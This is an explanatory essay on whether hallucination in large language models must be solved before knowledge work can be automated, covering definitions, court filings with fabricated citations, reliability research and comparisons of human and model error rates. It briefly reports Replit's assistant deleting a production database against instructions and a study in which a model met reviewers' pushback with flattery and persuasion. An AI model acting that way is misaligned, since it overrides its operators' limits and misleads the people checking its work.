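# Must hallucination in large language models be solved before knowledge work can be automated?

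## What hallucination, reliability and automation mean

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that use one. The models' answers are fluent and often right, but some are false without any sign of it, and researchers call these hallucinations. Law firms, banks and software companies now use the models for work that used to need a trained person. People disagree about whether these companies can hand that work over completely while the models still hallucinate, partly because people on both sides use "hallucination", "solved" and "automated" in several senses.

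In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York judge for an emergency motion it had filed in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Its lawyers had used AI tools in drafting the motion, which cited nonexistent cases and misquoted real ones. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the firm's ordinary citation check missed the errors. Opposing lawyers found them. The firm listed about three dozen corrections, not all of them for errors due to AI. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reported that a number of the corrections involved seemingly imagined passages from real cases.

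A motion like this can fail the client in at least four ways. It can make a false statement, such as citing a case that never existed. It can attribute to a document something the document does not contain. It can omit a precedent that runs against the client. Or it can rest on poor judgement, such as asking for emergency relief when a slower application had a better chance. Only the first two, which we call factual errors and source errors, are hallucinations. Either of the other two can lose the case even if every sentence in the motion is accurate.

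Omissions and falsehoods are harder to separate than that list suggests. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, that applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws and linked to a real decision describing it. The answer omitted that the Supreme Court had overruled that standard in 2022, and so misstated current law. Other omissions mislead without making any sentence false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives the example of paltering, or deceiving with partial truths, which it classes separately from hallucination. A model that never hallucinated could still mislead readers in this way.

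### Answers from memory and answers from documents

A model builds its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes which tokens are likely to follow the text so far, adds one of the likeliest, and repeats. It learns the patterns of language in pretraining, on a huge collection of text. Developers then adjust its answers in post-training, often to reduce hallucination. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater point out in their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that nothing in token-by-token prediction checks whether a sentence is true. This doesn't show that the word-by-word method causes hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that human speakers also produce one word at a time. They look for the cause in the statistics of training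 and in tests that reward a guess over "I don't know".

Suppose someone asks a model what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. The model can answer from memory, using what it learned in training. Researchers call this the closed-book setting. It works for a famous case, but for an obscure one the model may give a plausible but wrong year. In the open-book setting, a search program first finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, so the model can consult them when it answers. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.

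Open-book answering reduces factual errors but allows errors in the use of sources. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and the product replied with a real case that a different judge had decided. Their coding scheme for such answers separates whether an answer is correct from whether the cited source supports it. If a model is asked whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, and it says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the answer is correct and grounded. If it says yes but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on a different subject, the answer is correct but misgrounded. The scheme counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. It classes a yes with no citation, or a refusal to answer, as "incomplete", because neither makes a false assertion.

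Misgrounded answers are harder to catch than invented cases. A search can show that a case does not exist, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the point. One filing can contain both kinds of error. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent instance, two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT for their research. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions on the subject, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in *Mata*.

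An outsider cannot fully classify the errors in the Prince motion because Sullivan & Cromwell has not disclosed which tools its lawyers used. If a tool had the text of a case in its prompt and still produced a quotation missing from it, the tool departed from its source. If it had no text, it filled a gap from memory. The judge sees the same false quotation either way, but supplying the document is a remedy only in the second case, since in the first the firm had already supplied it.

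### Intrinsic, extrinsic and a more exact definition

Much of the research literature uses two older terms from work on machine-generated summaries. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source text, while an *extrinsic* one adds a claim that can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. The intrinsic example is a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. The extrinsic example is "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", a sentence about an animal that never existed.

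The meaning of "extrinsic" has since changed. Kalai and colleagues apply it to output that contradicts the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) restricts it to output inconsistent with the training data, which has odd-looking results. If a user asks a model in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and its training data end in September 2023, it may answer Tokyo. The right answer is Paris, but under the *HalluLens* definition the model has not hallucinated, because its answer agrees with its training data. If a user instead gives a model a document that places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where they took place according to the document, *HalluLens* counts the answer "Paris" as a hallucination, even though the Games did take place there.

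This division makes sense for people who build models, because fixing the Tokyo answer requires newer data and fixing the Paris answer requires closer attention to the text. It is less useful to a client who pays for advice, since outdated law presented as current does the same damage whether or not it was once correct. The wider sense of hallucination is better for the question of delegating work. It counts both answers as hallucinations, Tokyo as a factual error and Paris as a source error.

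*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to end the confusion by requiring testers to specify three things: a reference world, which determines what counts as true; a view, which is the part of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy, which determines which source wins when two disagree. The tester then breaks the model's response to an input into single claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. The response contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false.

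Their example is a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if *W* is the prompt, but not if *W* is the actual world. A vendor's announcement that a product hallucinates 40% less therefore means little until the vendor names the reference world. The scheme has a weakness for professional use. It classes claims that nobody can check as unknown rather than as hallucinations, but a lawyer who states such a claim as established fact has a problem. Source error, as used above, includes uncheckable claims stated as fact.

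Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" only for a model's wrong picture of the world. They exclude cases where a model may carry signs of its own uncertainty but training has pushed it to answer confidently anyway. Kalai and colleagues treat those confident guesses as central to the problem. The disagreement matters to someone designing a remedy, but the reader of a legal memo cannot tell the two kinds of error apart.

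### The dispute over the word

In a person, a hallucination is a false perception, but a language model perceives nothing. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* therefore prefers *confabulation*, meaning a plausible fabrication without intent to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, had already argued for changing the metaphor because a more accurate one would improve understanding among researchers and the public. Supporters add that the word is kinder to people with mental illness. However, it still compares the model to a human mind, an objection recorded in *Confabulation* (2024).

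*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines "confabulation" narrowly, as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Repeating the question exposes this kind of error, but not a misconception that the model learned in training and repeats every time.

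The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, propose the word *bullshit* in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They argue that the word fits a program designed to produce text that looks truthful, with no concern for truth, and they apply it to true outputs as well as false ones. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words, even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong model for these errors.

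Employers need to find out how often a model's output is wrong and whether anyone can tell when it is, and both can be measured. They need not go as far as Hicks and colleagues, whose argument implies that reducing the number of false statements would cure nothing, because the true ones come from the same process, which is indifferent to truth. Hicks and colleagues overstate this indifference when they see little reason to connect a model's outputs with any internal representation. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which models' internal activity helped predict whether their answers were correct. Hicks and colleagues' argument about blame is stronger. The word "hallucination" suggests a mishap inside the machine, and it can draw attention away from the people who built the program or relied on it. At Sullivan & Cromwell, a partner, Andrew Dietderich, took personal responsibility for the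 filing.

### Reliability, agents and automation

Two systems may each get 90 tasks in 100 right, with one failing on every question of foreign law and nothing else, while the other fails at random. A firm can safely give the first system its domestic questions, but it can never be sure which of the second system's answers to trust. The two are equally accurate but differ in reliability, which is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a claim of reliability is meaningless without a definition of failure and a statement of the conditions of use. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician takes the wrong action, though no single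 component appears to have failed in isolation.

They also count it as reliable behaviour when a system finds its reasoning incomplete and stops or passes the matter to a person. Declining to answer in this way is called abstention. It works best alongside calibration, which means that stated confidence matches actual success, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. When a system abstains, the work remains undone. If a research assistant declines to say whether a precedent exists, it has told the user nothing false, but the user still has to look for one.

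An *agent* is a model that works through many steps with tools such as files, a web browser or program code, so it can act on a false statement. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent is told to press "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and a cancel button. It tries to click a Submit button that does not exist, which is a hallucination about the page. If it had identified the buttons correctly and then pressed cancel, that would have been a planning error. Chrysos, Li and colleagues, in *Agentic AI in the Wild*, consider hallucination more serious in agents because they make sequences of decisions without continuous human oversight.

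A language model assists with a task when a person reviews its output before it takes effect, and automates the task when nobody does. The same model can do either. When an airline's chatbot quotes a fare rule to a customer and no employee sees the reply first, the airline has automated the task of answering. Sullivan & Cromwell's manual required lawyers to check all AI-generated work before it left the firm, so under the firm's own rules the drafting of the Prince motion was assistance. But nobody caught the false citations before they reached the court, so the firm had unintentionally automated that part of the work.

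Automation can also apply to a task, a job or an occupation. A *task* is one piece of work, such as finding precedents for a motion. A *job* is the set of tasks one employee does, which for a junior lawyer might include research, drafting, phone calls and checking other people's citations. An *occupation* is everyone who does that kind of job. A firm can automate research and keep all its junior lawyers, who then spend more time on their other tasks. It can also hire fewer of them while the occupation continues with fewer people or lower pay. Evidence that a model can do a task is therefore weak evidence that the job can be automated, and weaker evidence that the occupation can be. Hallucination also adds a task, because somebody has to check the model's output.

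### What "solved" and "prerequisite" can mean

Taken literally, solving hallucination means building a model that never makes a false or unsupported statement, which is very demanding. But Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, so the standard must also require the model to keep doing useful work.

A second standard is that the model make fewer false statements than a competent human. Applying it requires a human error rate on the same task and a way to weigh errors, since a wrong page number and an invented case would otherwise count equally despite doing very different harm.

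A third standard allows the model to make false statements as long as the system flags all of them. Suppose a motion has 60 citations, three of them false. If the system flags five, including the three, a lawyer has to check only five cases. If it flags 50, the warnings are accurate enough but nearly useless, because the lawyer still has to check most of the citations. Flags have to separate right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination, and a system can be well calibrated overall but discriminate poorly.

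The difficulty of defining hallucination affects all three standards. In 2023 LexisNexis, the company behind Lexis+ AI, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents, which would also be true of a product that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

"Prerequisite" is just as elastic. Each of its senses is open to a different kind of counter-evidence.

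| Without a solution, automation is… | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| impossible | No system that hallucinates can do the work unreviewed to an acceptable standard | A system that hallucinates and does so |
| unprofitable | Checking the output and paying for mistakes cost more than the labour saved | Firms that come out ahead after both costs |
| not permitted | Courts, regulators, insurers or clients will not accept unreviewed output | Any of them accepting it |

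The claim that hallucination makes automation impossible depends heavily on what "acceptable standard" means. Companies already let chatbots built on language models answer customers directly, so some automation is possible with models that hallucinate. Someone who thinks legal drafting is different needs to say what standard a draft has to meet and whether the typical human draft meets it.

Permission to automate a task can be independent of how well a model performs it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. The rule applies however good the model is, and a firm whose model hallucinates can already comply by paying someone to look up every case.

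## The case that hallucination must be solved first

Florida's rule requires someone to check every citation in a court filing. Many critics of language models think that any firm using the models for serious work has to check their output in the same way, even where no rule requires it, and that the checking defeats the purpose of using them. They have made this argument piecemeal in interviews, opinion pieces and papers. Its strongest version has four premises.

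| | Step in the argument | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional work needs a low rate of serious error. | How small errors add up over long tasks; Who answers for the mistakes |
| 2 | Models make serious errors without warning, in the same confident voice they use when they are right. | Whether hallucination can be eliminated; Whether hallucination rates are falling; How much professional work fails because of hallucination |
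| 3 | A person must therefore check everything. | Whether agents succeed every time |
| 4 | Checking takes much of the time that the model saved. | Whether checking costs less than doing the work |
| 5 | So the worker stays. | Whether work is being replaced anyway, and how fast |

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, comes closest to accepting the whole argument. Others defend one or two of its steps, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

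### How much error the work can bear

Marcus dismisses the fear that generative AI will eliminate white-collar jobs, because in too many of them "getting the right answer actually matters" (*Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, The Star, 2025), though this leaves open how often the answer has to be right.

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, describes the road to a dependable product as a "march of nines" in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine. The second is 99%, the third 99.9%, and he thinks each takes about the same amount of work. In 1,000 attempts, going from 90% to 99% removes 90 failures, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes less than one. By this reckoning, a demonstration that works 90% of the time represents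 a fifth of the work needed to reach 99.999%. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the product was very close. He then spent five years at Tesla getting through, by his own rough count, two or three nines.

The later nines matter only where failure does serious harm, and Karpathy says that may not be true of many industries, tasks and jobs. He thinks it is true of production software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He also grants that software changes far faster than anything in the physical world, so reliability could improve much more quickly in accounting than it did in driving. His low opinion of agents in that interview may be out of date. Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026), a news digest, reports that by March 2026 he was saying coding agents had started to work in December, though he was still talking about the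 nines.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether anyone reviews its output. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. They point out that coding assistants, whose output a person reviews, spread widely despite imperfect reliability.

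Their claim is about reliability, which is broader than hallucination. For example, they cite an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against instructions. That is a serious failure whether or not the assistant said anything false. In their simulated customer-service tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A model that never hallucinated could still fail in these ways, so the paper better supports the view that reliability must come first than the view that hallucination must be solved first. Marcus's more recent writing is also about more than hallucination. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he objects to what agents have done online, writing that current agents "simply cannot be trusted" and comparing them to cars with defective brakes.

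Engineers in some fields specify an acceptable error rate. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The acceptable rate for a tax return is much less clear, and premise 1 is vague without such a figure.

### Why a hallucination may be worse than a human mistake

Human employees make serious errors too. Premise 2 therefore has to show that a model's errors are worse in some respect besides their number.

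People who hold this view usually argue that hallucinations come without warning. A junior accountant who is unsure of a figure will often hesitate, ask, or leave a note, and the reviewer looks there first. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that AI "severs confidence from correctness". Reviewers have more trouble finding what needs scrutiny because the output looks excellent everywhere. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, compares the model to an extraordinarily fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and gives few clues about where to look.

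"Without warning" is a little too strong. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. But picking out the wrong answers takes discrimination, which means giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as web research, where some of the newest models were worse.

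People also expect more errors on harder tasks. A lawyer who can explain a complicated tax treaty will probably not get the date of a famous case wrong, and a supervisor plans the review accordingly. Marcus, in *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)* (2026), calls current AI "jagged", meaning that it is good at some things and not others, and is liable to make silly, sometimes hard-to-detect mistakes even on tasks it is good at. Rabanser and colleagues found that models coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Feigh cites research suggesting that people tend to see an agent as either capable or incapable. If so, people who see a model answer several hard questions well may trust it more than they should on easy ones.

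Hallucination might do more harm at scale. Thousands of firms can run copies of one model, and if it learned a misconception in training, every copy has it. Two accountants who trained at different firms are less likely to share a misconception. Asking a second copy of the model to check the first would be little use against such an error. Switching to a competitor's model might not help much either because, as Patel remarks, models can learn from the same text and from each other.

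This part of the case is mostly inference, and some of the evidence goes against it. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. So many failures do not recur even in the same model on the same task. A developer who finds a shared misconception can also try to fix it for everybody at once, which nobody can do with ten thousand separate human ones.

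Finally, the model is not accountable for its work. Feigh traces the problem to the engineer David Woods, who in 1985 described a double bind in which automation has the practical authority but the human keeps the responsibility. The AI reporter Benj Edwards lost his job in 2026 for publishing quotes that an AI had invented, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). Human authors have a reason to be careful because they fear that outcome, but a model faces nothing comparable.

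The lack of warning is the difference that matters most to the argument, because it is the reason a firm would have to check everything. If models reliably marked their doubtful statements, a firm could tolerate the other differences.

### Checking everything

A reviewer who checks only the passages that seem doubtful will miss the errors that seem fine, so everything has to be checked. This applies to large firms too, since *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that even the world's largest accounting firms have not brought hallucination under control.

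Feigh thinks checking is harder than employers assume. Someone writing a memo generally knows when it is good enough to stop, but someone checking it does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. She cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. People also tend to find easily read prose more credible. She compares reviewers to airport screeners, who miss unusual threats more often than common ones. This suggests that as developers reduce a model's hallucinations, reviewers may become worse at catching those that remain.

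Some users cannot check a model's output. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes people who lack the background to judge the legal language or code that a model gives them, and who may not realise when something has gone wrong. Even people who are willing to check can miss most errors. In an experiment reported in Illingworth's *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (2026), people working alone caught 36.7% of an AI's errors, while people with an AI assistant caught 20.6%.

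This evidence shows why unreviewed output is risky, but it also suggests that human review often fails to achieve the low error rate that premise 1 requires. Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to check everything, yet the false citations still reached the judge. Someone who insists on human review has to explain why its failures are tolerable when the model's are not.

Checking a model's work also takes time. Axios notes that double-checking can use up the hours saved, and Feigh adds that finding an error starts another round of correcting and rechecking. Longer tasks need more checking because early mistakes carry forward. Marcus's *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* cites an early test in which models tracked account balances through a year of real business data and their errors tended to compound.

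### What 80,000 users told Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has asked its users what worries them about AI, and their answers bear on several of the premises. Saffron Huang led the study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026. During one week of December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people took part, across 159 countries and 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, working from a set list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. To learn about people's worries, it asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one interview could fall into several.

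Unreliability was the most common concern, raised in 26.7% of interviews, compared with 22.3% for jobs and the economy and 21.9% for human autonomy. The category includes hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and checking so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using AI, so it overlaps heavily with premises 2 to 4. One American respondent complained of a permanent "fact-check tax" from an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong. Still, respondents named 2.3 concerns on average, and for many, unreliability was not the main one. Worry about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of how someone felt about AI overall.

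Anthropic also counted how many people mentioned particular benefits and harms anywhere in the interview. On decision-making, 37% mentioned harm from unreliability and 22% mentioned better decisions. Of those who mentioned the harm, 79% had experienced it first-hand. Nearly half of all lawyers had experienced unreliability first-hand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefit to their decisions. They seem to have found the models untrustworthy but still worth using, as one would expect of an assistant. The figures on time give less support to the case for solving hallucination first. Half of respondents mentioned saving time, and only 18% mentioned productivity gains that proved illusory, either because they had to check the output or because expectations at work had risen.

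All the respondents were active Claude users, so the study leaves out people who had given up on the product. The interviewer also asked about hopes before worries. Both choices probably made the answers more positive than the general public's would be, but unreliability was still the top worry. The study is good evidence that people who like the technology are familiar with the problem. It does not measure how often models are wrong, and it cannot show that their errors keep anyone employed. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the respondents with the largest speedups from AI were more worried about losing their jobs to it.

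### The weakest premise

Of all the claims in this case, supporters most heavily qualify the claim that checking takes much of the time saved. Feigh writes in the Kansas Press Association article that the research does not establish a universal verification "tax". She cites productivity gains from generative AI in office work, but also a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI while believing they had been faster. She argues that employers should ask whether the person and the model together produce trustworthy work at a lower total cost, rather than how quickly they produce a first draft.

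That reply is sensible, but making it means giving up the general claim. The effort of checking then has to be measured for each kind of work, and there is no reason to expect the same result for a legal brief and a travel itinerary.

Even if checking AI output takes considerable time, it also doesn't follow that every worker keeps their job. If checking a memo takes a fifth of the time needed to write one, a firm that employed five memo writers needs only one person to review the AI's memos. Karpathy expects something similar in call centres, with AI handling 80% of the volume and passing the rest to people, who would also supervise teams of five AIs. This supervised work still counts as assistance in the strict sense, even though it employs fewer people.

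Karpathy answers that many jobs are much harder than call-centre work, and that some companies will probably replace workers with AI and then rehire. Marcus answers that tasks are not jobs. He also writes in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) that the effects on employment have so far been more modest than some people expected. But most of his nine reasons for thinking that jobs are safe for now have nothing to do with hallucination. They include the difficulty models have with diagrams and blueprints, and the amount of work that is physical. If those reasons are right, workers will keep their jobs even when models stop making things up, because hallucination is only one of several problems that developers would have to solve.

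## The case that automation can go ahead without solving it

If diagrams and physical work also keep people employed, hallucination may not deserve special attention in the debate. Some people who deny that developers must solve it first say that organisations can manage a model's false statements as they already manage their employees' mistakes. Others say that something else holds automation back, such as missing context, poor judgement or slow-moving institutions. A person can accept either view without the other. If errors are manageable, a firm could hand over a good deal of work now, but if institutions are the main obstacle, it might be years before anyone let even a model that never stated a falsehood work alone.

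### Managing errors as employers always have

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he suspected that models hallucinate less often than people do, though "in more surprising ways". He added that it depends on how you measure it. He was speaking at Code with Claude, the company's developer event, and Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) takes the remark from TechCrunch. Amodei was giving his suspicion rather than a measured result, and his company sells these models.

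At the end of his sentence, he also concedes a point to the other side, because firms have built their review around the mistakes that people make, and surprising mistakes are more likely to get through. Anthropic had just had an example. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude had produced an incorrect citation in an expert report by Olivia Chen, one of the company's data scientists, for a lawsuit over song lyrics. Because of the error, Chen was accused of citing a made-up academic report. A manual review had missed the error, which an associate at Anthropic's law firm called an "honest citation mistake".

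In his blog post *Hallucinations and human work*, the writer Seth Godin says that people at work mostly turn simple inputs into outputs with little understanding of the overall system. He thinks it doesn't much matter that a model doesn't "know" what it is doing, because most of the time employees don't either. He grants that models are worse at designing whole systems than at writing code line by line, but says the same of most programmers.

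Employers can tolerate their workers' mistakes because they have ways of containing them. They divide the labour, so that the clerk who approves an invoice is not the one who pays it. They review important work before it goes out and check a sample of the rest. If a company sends 10,000 routine letters a month, someone might read 400 of them, find errors in eight, and estimate that about 2% of all the letters contain errors. The company can also insure itself against losses from the errors it misses. It could do all of this if a model wrote the letters. Sampling would still count as automation in the strict sense, because 9,600 letters would go out unread.

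Sampling shows the company how many letters are wrong but not which ones. That may be tolerable when a customer who gets a wrong letter can complain. Sampling would not have helped Sullivan & Cromwell, which had one motion to get right. Insurance works best when mistakes are independent, but if thousands of firms rely on a model that makes the same mistake for all of them, their claims could arrive together.

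BigDATAwire's *Can We Learn to Live with AI Hallucinations?* (2025) describes firms that use a second model to check the first one's answers. If the second model detects a hallucination, the system can change the prompt and try again until it detects none. The search company Pearl gives customers an AI answer, then lets them ask an expert to verify it and talk to the expert. Pearl has contracted with 12,000 experts in fields such as medicine, law, car repair and pet health.

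Pearl's chief executive, Andy Kurtzig, nonetheless put the hallucination rate in professional services at roughly 37% in April 2025, and said that people would sue a doctor who was right only 63% of the time. The figure is an old estimate from someone who sells human verification. Patients would also sue that doctor because other doctors do much better, so Kurtzig's complaint is that models fall short of competent people, which doesn't show that they must never be wrong.

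Review can also fail when a reviewer asks the model about a doubt. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The model responded with persuasion instead of corrections, and it used techniques such as flattery more as they pushed back more. A reviewer with a doubt should therefore check the source instead of asking the model whether it is sure.

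Error management is most convincing for work like the letters, where there are many similar items and mistakes are easy to correct. To extend it to professional work, its supporters need to know how often professionals are wrong.

### How often people get it wrong

Anyone with the source can check whether a citation is accurate. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations, meaning claims that medical writers attributed to a source. An estimated 16.9% of the quotations were wrong in some way, and 8.0% of all quotations had major errors, which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. In one major error, writers made a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was a reference to "42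 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in quotation accuracy since this research began in the 1980s. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so chatbots can have played almost no part in them. The error rate varies so much between studies that, by their calculation, a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Even 5% is high for published work that had usually been through peer review.

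*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the model gave 2,736 references in response to 350 queries about 70 orthopaedic recommendations. It had fabricated 7.13% of them, and only 49.34% were correct in every detail. The fabrication rate isn't directly comparable with the 8.0% figure for people, which mostly covers real sources that don't support the claim.

People probably invent sources much less often, though a reliable human rate is hard to find. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* supposes that human researchers rarely do it, and its authors knew of no reported cases. But *GhostCite* (2026) mentions early citation studies that found entirely non-existent sources, and attributes such human errors to carelessness. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) also notes that some references matched no real publication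 even before language models. Unmatched references are a poor measure of human invention, because a badly garbled title or an obscure foreign journal can also prevent a match. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) therefore treats the older unmatched citations as a baseline of ordinary errors and attributes only the later excess to hallucination.

A firm can avoid much of the problem by choosing a tool that searches for references instead of recalling them. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence returned invented citations. The authors think OpenEvidence may be searching existing collections of medical literature, though its makers have not disclosed its source data.

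It is fairer to compare people and the model on the same task. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) did this for discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco had GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old, summarise the notes from 100 hospital stays. Twenty-two physicians then judged the model's summaries and the ones physicians had originally written, without knowing which were which. They rated the two about equally for overall quality but found more errors in the model's.

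| Average errors per summary | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| All errors | 1.82 | 2.91 |

The difference in hallucinations was small enough to be chance, so on the study's own definition the model hallucinated about as often as the physicians, not less often, as Amodei suspects models do. The researchers counted inaccuracies separately, but a statement that contradicts the patient's notes is a source error, which is also a hallucination in the wider sense. Adding the first two rows gives 0.96 for the physicians and 1.16 for the model. The physicians' figure may be too high, because a doctor who has met the patient can know something true that nobody wrote in the notes. On either count, the model was fairly close to the physicians on false statements and much worse on omissions.

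*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments at a Dutch hospital. In each pair, a physician wrote one summary and GPT-4o wrote the other, which nobody edited. Clinicians who did not know who had written each summary rated GPT-4o's about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of GPT-4o's for routine use.

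That is slightly below the human standard, and in ordinary use the hospital requires clinicians to review and edit the drafts. Stanford (2026) reports that a pilot in its own hospitals found AI-written summaries safe, and that using the tool was associated with lower burnout scores.

Discharge summaries are unusual in having both human and model error rates for the same task, from judges who did not know whether a person or a model wrote each summary. Anyone who proposes the human error rate as the standard for medical coding, auditing or legal review needs the same kind of comparison in that field, because a rate for summaries or citations won't transfer.

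### Omissions, context and slow institutions

The San Francisco reviewers judged that 11 of the errors could cause permanent harm or worse. The model made six of them and the physicians made five. Ten were omissions and one was an inaccuracy, so eliminating hallucination would have prevented at most one. This is a small sample from one task, but it supports the view that other limits matter more than hallucination.

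Missing context may have been part of the problem in the Dutch study. The model could read clinicians' notes, but it had no separate access to laboratory results, scans or vital signs. If no one had mentioned a scan in the notes, the model could not include it. The hospital's software department could give the model more of the record, which has little to do with solving hallucination.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society. This is one of four theses behind the work of STABL, a non-profit research organisation that the essay announces. The others are that AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits, that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform,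 and that society needs many defences against AI's risks, of which aligning the models is only one and resilience is the most neglected.

The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues remark that some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption, since they concentrate on slowing the technology down. People in the opposite corner treat today's professions and procedures as fixed and insist that AI fit around them. People in the missing quadrant take both seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues think there are too few of them.

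Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that faster drug discovery won't shorten clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the bottleneck but should also ask whether drug testing itself can become faster. One could ask the same of Florida's citation rule. If lawyers must verify every authority, could a court accept an automatic check that each case exists, and keep human effort for checking whether the case supports the point?

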